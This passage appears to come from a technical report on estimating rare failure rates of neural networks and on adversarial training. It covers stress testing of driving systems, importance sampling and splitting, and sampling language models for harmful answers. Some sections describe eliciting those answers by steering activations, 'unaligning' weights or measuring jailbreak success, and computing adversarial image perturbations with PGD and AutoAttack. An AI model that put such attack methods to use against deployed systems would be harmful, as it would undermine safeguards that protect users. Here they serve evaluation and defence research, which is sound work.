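Neuron coverage is still used. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) uses it to score test inputs, and Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) include it in *ADEPT*, a tool that gathers many such measures because practitioners found them hard to run.

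### Adaptive stress testing

The methods so far mostly test one image at a time, whereas a car usually crashes after a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Koren and colleagues (2018) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The system under test runs in a simulator, where a search agent chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors, at each step and learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward.

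Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road. The car needs 10 metres to stop. Every half second it measures the distance to the pedestrian, and it brakes as soon as a reading falls below 25 metres. The simulation starts with the pedestrian 22 metres away, so the car takes readings at 22, 17 and 12 metres. By the next reading it is too late. The agent chooses the three sensor errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Its reward is:

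R = −Σₜ (eₜ/4)²/2 − penalty

penalty = 0 if the car hits the pedestrian, and 100 + 10 · d if it stops d metres short

Apart from a constant, the first term is the logarithm of how likely the errors are, so large errors lower the agent's reward more than small ones. The fixed 100 makes a plausible collision score higher than any safe stop. The distance d gives credit for near misses, so the agent can improve before it has caused a collision.

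| Errors chosen (metres) | Outcome | Likelihood term | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Stops 12 m short | 0 | 220 | −220 |
| +3, 0, 0 | Stops 7 m short | −0.3 | 170 | −170.3 |
| +3, +8, 0 | Stops 2 m short | −2.3 | 120 | −122.3 |
| +16, +16, +16 | Collision | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| +3, +8, +13 | Collision | −7.6 | 0 | −7.6 |

The last row is the best sequence the agent can find. Each error is just large enough to keep the reading at 25 metres, and the sequence is about 14 million times as likely as three errors of 16 metres. It shows an engineer that the car crashes if the sensor keeps reporting the pedestrian at the same distance while the car gets closer.

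How worrying that is depends on the noise model. If the errors are independent, the third alone is more than three standard deviations from the mean. But a frozen sensor would produce exactly this sequence through a single fault, so a model that treats the errors as independent greatly underestimates its probability. The search can also miss the best sequence in a realistic simulator, where there are far more disturbances to choose from.

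### No failures, many failures and repair

A search may find no failures because the search method is poor. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran four generators on the same digit classifier. DeepFault caused a failure from only 1% of its starting images, while AdvGAN succeeded with 99.1% and produced the images closest to the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. A tester who used only DeepFault might have concluded that the classifier was very robust.

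Finding many failures doesn't give a failure rate either. For one ImageNet classifier, the four generators caused failures from 32%, 34%, 43% and 100% of the starting images, but the generator that reached 100% was producing invalid images, some of them plain black. DeepHunter, which makes many variants of each image, found at least one failure for 34% of the starting images, but the classifier failed on only 2.3% of the variants. Neither figure is the failure probability λ, because DeepHunter doesn't produce images in the proportions that users will encounter. To calculate a probability from a deliberately biased sample, we need to know how likely each input is in use.

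Testers can argue that the purpose of stress testing is to find and repair faults. A developer who learns that her sign reader fails in snow can collect snowy photographs without knowing how often it snows. There is some evidence that such repairs also work beyond the specific inputs found. *Black-Box Testing* took the ten largest clusters of mistakes for each of two models. For each cluster, it retrained the model on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. Accuracy on these held-out images rose from zero to an average of 67% for one model and 69% for the other.

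On the other clusters, accuracy also rose from zero, to 28% and 30%. The researchers think that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. Some of the rise may be luck, since the models had got all of these images wrong beforehand and almost any retraining would probably correct a few. The difference of about 39 percentage points between the repaired clusters and the others is therefore a better estimate of what the targeted repair achieved. That is a useful improvement, but the models still misclassified about a third of the held-out images in the repaired clusters. The held-out images were also similar to the ones used for the repair, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sign reader retrained on falling snow would cope with snow frozen onto the sign.

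## How can the probability of a very rare failure be estimated?

A tester can estimate the failure rate in use from a stress test if she knows how much more or less often each input appears in the test than in use. Suppose half of the photographs in a test of the sign reader show snowy stop signs, which make up one sign in 10,000 on the road. Each failure on a snowy stop sign then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, and each failure on any other sign counts as 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. If the sign reader fails on all the snowy stop signs and no others, the weighted failures average 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 per photograph, which is the true failure probability.

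The corrected estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of snowy stop signs is accurate. If they are really ten times as common as assumed, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and testing more photographs won't reveal the mistake.

### Importance sampling

The general form of this method is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that produces many failures, and weights each failure by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability under q:

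λ ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ wrong(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of being sampled. The choice of q strongly affects how far a single estimate is from that average.

For example, a system whose only input is a number x from the standard normal distribution, and which fails when x exceeds 5, has a failure probability λ of about 2.9 in 10 million. With plain sampling, the relative error from n samples is about 1/√(nλ), so an error of 10% requires 100/λ samples, or about 350 million. If x is instead drawn from a normal distribution centred on 5, half of the draws are failures. Each failure has weight e^(12.5 − 5x), which is about 3.7 in a million at x = 5 and 2.5 in 100 million at x = 6. About 570 draws then give the same 10% error.

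Suppose the system also fails when x is below −5. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 in 10 million, but a sampler centred on 5 would reach the new region only about once in 10²³ draws. The tester's 570 draws will contain nothing from it, so her estimate will stay at 2.9 in 10 million, half the true rate. The error she calculates from the scatter of her weights will still be about 10%, and repeating the experiment would only make her more confident. The formula remains correct on average because the extremely rare draws from the missing region would carry weights of about 2 × 10¹⁶.

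Drawing half of the samples from a second distribution centred on −5 solves the problem, again with about 570 draws in total, but the tester must know that the second region exists. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method that automatically adjusts a mixture of sampling distributions. The method gave accurate estimates of probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in the paper's numerical examples. An adaptive method still has little information about a region that none of its samples has come near.

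### Splitting

Splitting, or subset simulation, approaches the failure in stages. It requires a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failure, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching the last one means failure. Then:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1))

If each factor is 0.1, six steps reach a probability of one in a million. For the standard normal variable, the thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. A tenth of all draws exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, and so on. The usual procedure is:

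1. Draw N inputs and set the threshold so that the top tenth pass it.
2. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are N again.
3. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies in the proportions in which they would occur naturally.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level, then multiply the fractions that passed.

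If the inputs at each level were independent, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% would take 5,400 inputs at each of six levels, or 32,400 in all. Plain sampling would take 100 million. Real runs need more than 32,400 because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that a probability of 10⁻⁵ requires roughly 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

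Splitting can also miss a failure region if the score is badly chosen. If the score is x, the first step discards every negative number, including the failure region below −5. Using |x| instead lets the procedure find both regions. For a car, the closest distance to a pedestrian is a natural score, but many failures have no obvious score. SCARCE learns its score from labelled examples, by measuring how close an input lies to known failures in a network's internal representation.

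### Probabilistic robustness

Researchers have often applied splitting to small random changes around a single image. Zhao defines the probabilistic robustness of a model f at input x as the share of such changes that leave the answer the same:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn at random within distance γ of x

If the answer on x was right, the share of x′ that causes failure is 1 − PR. Both figures depend on how x′ is drawn.

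The first estimator in Zhao's survey dates from 2019 and used splitting. Later ones added gradients to speed up the search. Developers can also train models to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a way to do this with less computation than adversarial training, and *PRBench* (2025) introduced the first standard benchmark for comparing the two approaches.

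Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on 100 images of handwritten digits, taking the failure rate over a million random perturbations of each image as the true value. On average, 0.403% of the perturbations changed the classifier's answer. The five versions of SCARCE were off by an average of 0.001 to 0.0015 percentage points per image. Conventional subset simulation gave a mean estimate of 0.96%, more than twice the true value, which the researchers attribute to a badly set threshold. The comparison shows how much a poor threshold can matter, but failures at a rate of 0.4% are not very rare, since about 25,000 plain random samples would measure that rate to within 10%.

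### Agents that drive and balance

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave an early demonstration on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. One agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and a random test of the same length would still have had a 7% chance of showing no falls.

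The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The finished agent failed too seldom to provide examples, so they used records of its earlier versions, which failed much more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, f(x). To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing each starting condition in proportion to its usual probability times √f(x). The square root gives the smallest error when the same starting condition can lead to either success or failure, if the predictions are right.

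| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the median agent, the predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. It cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by much less, 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure. The researchers checked the rates against 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of balancing, so these reductions are well supported.

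The method also helped to choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. Selecting with the predictor gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick.

All this relies on the finished agent failing in the same ways as its earlier versions. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor could steer the tests away from the new failures, as with the region below −5. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against new failures that are common enough for random testing to find.

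Later work has applied these methods to more realistic vehicles. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulated highway scenario where another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Adaptive stress testing and a method based on diffusion models both found failures where plain random testing found none. The paper uses them mainly to diagnose which kinds of sensor noise cause failures, which is a different task from estimating how often the truck would crash.

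*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that some studies report failure rates for self-driving systems without evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes. In one set of scenarios it examined, only 4 were distinct, and 48 others differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. Search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

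### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same photograph. A language model usually doesn't, because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a list of probabilities. Its failure probability therefore has two parts:

λ = Σₓ Op(x) · r(x)

where r(x) is the chance that a randomly drawn answer to prompt x is a failure. One model might fail every time on one prompt in a million, and another might fail once in a million answers on every prompt. Both have λ = 10⁻⁶. But a user who discovers the first model's bad prompt can cause the failure at will, while the second model's failure could happen to anybody who asks often enough.

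Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events that only rare inputs trigger. They removed the randomness from the output and estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling over the input text often found no triggering input and returned zero, so they applied splitting to the model's internal activations, which vary continuously and are easier to search. This gave less biased estimates than the best earlier method on models of one and four layers. The earlier method tended to overestimate, which the researchers think a cautious auditor might prefer.

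Researchers have given more attention in 2026 to failures that are rare among a model's outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewording could change r(x) by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt gives little information about a similar one.

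The simplest way to measure r(x) is to send the same prompt many times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts, taking up to 100 answers per prompt at each setting. Even on the narrowest definition of failure, the rates were 5.4% for Gemma 3N and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. On a broader definition that includes failing to refuse, Gemma's rate was 11 times GPT-OSS's, but when gibberish also counted, it was only 2.5 times. Repetition works well for failures this common, but by the 3/n bound, 100 answers without a failure can only bound a prompt's failure rate at about 3%. Broadwater multiplies the measured rates by the number of queries to predict incidents in deployment, which assumes that users will send similar prompts.

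### Making a language model fail more often

For rarer outputs, researchers alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Angell and colleagues push the model's activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

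Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, before and after further training to suppress a failure. In their main example, they had trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords with a function that takes the same time for any input. The failure is an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak the secret. ALE reverses the effect of the training on each token's probability:

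log p_α = log p_before + α · (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model and α = 0 the earlier one. Larger values go past the earlier model and make the failure common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures. For each failing answer, the researchers calculate how quickly the logarithm of its probability changes with α. The average of these slopes is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate P, so they can extend a straight line back to the trained model:

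log P(−1) ≈ log P(4.5) − 5.5 · slope

A preliminary scan sets α without labelled answers. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each measurement used 1,024 labelled answers, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

The line may not be straight, so Reichherzer and colleagues also apply importance sampling to the same 1,024 answers as a cross-check. Importance sampling was usually accurate when failures took a single form. In one programming task, however, the altered model produced none of the failing programs seen from the trained model, and the importance sampling estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate. The straight-line estimate was off by no more than a third. In another task, the straight-line estimate was only an eighth of the true rate. The evidence is also limited to one fairly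 small model writing short pieces of code.

Iterative unalignment can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights of a copy of the model so that it produces the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty makes the copy less likely to produce the event mostly in one easy way. They tested the method on 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, it needed about 1,100 samples to give an estimate within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. When training the copy is included, the reduction was still about 950-fold.

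In most of these events, one chosen token appeared in a continuation of "Once upon a time". When the event required three tokens in any order, the method reduced total computing at most 11-fold compared with plain sampling, and for the more common combinations it needed more computing. It also needs a signal for the direction in which to move the copy, which is easy to write for a word and harder for an event like an agent deleting a database.

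Two other methods do not require an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to splitting, which periodically moves more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that repeatedly edits a text and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried the editing method on their own events, it worked at moderate probabilities but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

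In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues estimate how often a user would succeed with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker. Their estimates differed by 2.6% on average from reference values that were themselves uncertain by about 28%. But the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the failure became rare only because the researchers multiplied that rate by the assumed share of attackers. The estimate also needs a correction factor derived from labelled examples. When the researchers reused the old factor for a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42%.

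### Which estimates had a true value to meet?

| Work | Failure or event | Rarest level checked | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Simulated humanoid falls | About 1 in 100,000 | 20 million random episodes |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answer | About 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 answers per request |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | A few in 100,000 | Direct counts of at least 5 failures |
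| Yang and colleagues | Chosen token appears | About 1 in a billion | Averages of the model's own token probabilities |
| Wang and colleagues, digits | Wrong digit | About 4 in 1,000 on average | A million perturbations per image |
| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | Unsafe answer | About 1 in 10,000 | A common rate scaled down by assumption |

Some of these comparisons are weak because they rest on very few observed failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct test of 10,000 answers will contain one failure on average, so it can't show whether Angell and colleagues' estimate is accurate at that level. Even a count of five failures is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The check by Yang and colleagues has a standard error of about 1% even for their rarest events. It works because the model calculates a probability for every token at every step, including tokens it never draws, and nothing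 similar exists for most harmful behaviour.

Confirming a rate of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion answers. For realistic failures of language models, the evidence therefore covers only rates down to a few in 100,000. Estimates below that depend on the altered model having produced every important form of the failure. Comparing two methods with different assumptions, as ALE does, can expose a bad estimate. But both of ALE's estimates come from the same 1,024 answers, so they could agree and still miss a kind of failure absent from those answers.

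## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Adversarial training searches for a model's failures during training, so that the model can learn to correct them. At every step, an attack algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that makes the model fail, and the model then trains on the changed images.

A linear classifier shows why small changes can do so much damage. It multiplies each value xⱼ in the image by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive:

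score(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ + b

An attacker who may change every value by up to ε, and wants to raise the score, should add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by:

ε · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, an attack moves the score by about 0.96, although no single value contributes more than about 0.0003. If each value instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, 55 times less. This is why random sampling so rarely finds adversarial examples.

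### Training against a search

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the worst change exactly. Deep networks are not linear, so the developer has to search for it. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer y a low probability. Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, makes the average of the worst losses small:

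min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The usual search for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

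δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

Suppose that α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, that the change to one value starts at +3/255, and that the gradient stays positive. The change grows to 5/255, then to 7/255, and then stops at 8/255, because 9/255 would exceed the budget.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical for CIFAR-10. One training step goes roughly as follows:

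1. Take a batch of 1,024 images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run ten PGD steps on every image, with the network's parameters held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then take the next batch.

The attack has to start again at each training step, because the parameters have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones. With ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

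Many developers, including Bartoldson and colleagues, use a variant called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It treats accuracy and stability separately:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities move when the image changes. The second term doesn't depend on the right answer. Suppose the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% on the clean photograph and 60% on the altered one, with the rest going to "speed limit". With β = 5, the first term is 0.11 and the second is 1.13, so most of the loss comes from the change in the model's probabilities. A larger β usually gives a more robust model with lower clean accuracy.

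PGD may miss the worst change. Whatever δ it returns, the loss at that δ is at most the true maximum, so the search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. A small training loss can mean that the network is robust, or that the attack was bad at finding its weaknesses. This is why adversarial training yields no certificate, even for the training images themselves. (Certified training minimises an upper bound instead.)

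### What happens when the attack is too weak

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size: δ = ε · sign(∇L). If the network were linear within the budget, this would be the worst possible change. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained the same kind of network with FGSM at several budgets and then tested it with AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks:

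| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 61.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| 12/255 | 80.2% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, the network resists the single-step attack it was trained on but misclassifies every image under a stronger attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it does not show up in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 6/255 left clean accuracy at about 48.5%, while robust accuracy against PGD fell from 25.9% to 0.08%, slightly below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

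Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to the gradient g, which becomes concentrated in a few of the image's values. They measure this with an effective number of values:

(Σⱼ |gⱼ|)² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

One measure of how evenly the gradient is spread across a CIFAR-10 image equals 3,072 if all the image's values matter equally, and 1 if only one matters. It drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting sets in. A possible explanation is that FGSM changes every value by the full ε, including those where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. One remedy reduces the changes to such values when the gradient is concentrated. With a single gradient step per attack, it reached 42.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 79.8% clean accuracy. Its success is some evidence for the explanation, although adding random noise before the step also prevents the collapse at this budget.

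A slower problem, robust overfitting, affects multi-step training too. The network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Mehouachi and Jabari saw a gradual decline of this kind when they trained for 200 passes through the data. Developers usually respond by stopping training early. More data should also help, and Bartoldson and colleagues generated so many synthetic images for their main experiments that the networks trained on almost every image only once.

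Weak attacks are just as misleading in testing. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report the following figures for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, all at the same budget:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| FGSM | 57.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% |

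The choice of attack can even determine whether a defence appears to help or hurt. CIFS, an add-on from 2021, raised this network's accuracy by 2.2 points under 20-step PGD but lowered it by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. The add-on that Gonçalves and colleagues propose raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack, so it is probably a real improvement, but less than a third as large as the gain measured under PGD.

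### AutoAttack, masked gradients and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack, so it needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

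The gradient-free attack is included because a defence can hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a network first rounds every colour value in an image to one of 16 levels. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. The network looks robust to PGD, but changes that push values over a rounding threshold can still fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscation. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a real case, k-WTA, a defence that kept only the strongest activations in each layer. Researchers later found that its apparent robustness came partly from masked gradients.

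An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. Against the rounding network, an attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, then check whether the resulting image fools the real network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives a recent example of how much this matters. Its method adds a final stage to an existing robust network. This stage compares an image's features with a typical example of each class, which it computes partly from the network's own predictions on the current batch of images. Because those predictions can change abruptly, the gradients are unreliable. In preliminary experiments, a version that relied entirely on the current batch had no real robustness, since images that fooled the original network also fooled the new one.

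Wang therefore attacks two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and tries the resulting images on the real model. Wang then runs Square Attack and reports the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks produced. This procedure is sensible, but people who invent a defence rarely have the strongest motivation to break it.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and differ from each other, so they make a poor basis for a ranking. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes some kinds of models, such as those whose gradients are mostly zero or whose answers are random. Its maintainers argue that with these restrictions one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, but they also invite adaptive evaluations and want to show the lowest known accuracy for each model.

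### The best results and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The columns for lost clean accuracy show the robust models' average loss in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model and then against one with the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Models | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Cost against best | Cost against similar |
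|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.78% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures. It is only approximate, since Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 models. With exact matches alone, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points. The best recent models lose less accuracy than the average one, but they still lose some. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%.

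Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many inputs come from an attacker. An ordinary classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy misclassifies practically every attacked image at this budget. The most robust model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% of attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes in total only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. That share is quite plausible for a spam or malware filter, but not for a car's sign reader. However, a mistake that an attacker chooses may do more harm than an ordinary one.

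Wang reports a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding the new final stage to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. But Wang evaluated on a quarter of the test images and used a different set of attacks, so 76.4% isn't clearly better than 75.28%. The 2.3-point gain over the original network is more informative because both figures come from the same attacks.

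On ImageNet, progress has been faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% at the usual budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) then showed that small changes in architecture could matter a great deal, most notably using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a much larger network on about a billion web images and beat the previous record of close to 60% by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%. This is well above the best ImageNet model in VanillaBench, which covers only models listed on RobustBench.

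More data seems to help in general, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the success rate of attacks on a range of models to the number x of training images:

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(x)

By this formula, going from a million images to a billion lowers the success rate from about 37% to 27%. Some of that reduction may be due to model size, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. One network trained only on ImageNet did about as well as others trained on far more data, which suggests that architecture and training method can compensate for a large shortfall in data.

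### A predicted plateau near 90%

In 2024, ordinary classifiers had almost perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best robust accuracy was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula like those used for language models:

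L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it with 71.6% robust accuracy. With more computing, a larger network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and 93.68% clean accuracy.

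At larger scales, the fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computing. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record model had used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate is an extrapolation by a factor of nearly a billion, and its exact value is unreliable. It also applies to only one family of networks trained by one method. It is safer to conclude that scaling up this method would not solve the problem with any realistic amount of computing, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures.

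They also looked at why the curve might level off below 100%. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

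Assuming people would classify the remaining 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

I would not read much into the close agreement between 90.46% and the plateau, since one number comes from three people who knew the project and the other from a very long extrapolation. The attacks also targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. The researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, which may overstate its accuracy, because the other 7,371 images may include some too. But the basic finding seems sound. Robust accuracy assumes that a change within the budget never alters the right answer, but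 at 8/255 on such tiny photographs, it does for perhaps 7% of the test set. The same problem can arise in training, where the network then learns to answer "horse" for an image that no longer shows one.

Since then, the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench has risen by only 1.6 points, to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues set this record by taking Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. Wang's higher figure also comes from modifying that network. Neither gain required a larger training run. The small rise fits the prediction that scaling would improve robustness slowly, but it may also reflect a loss of interest, since Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

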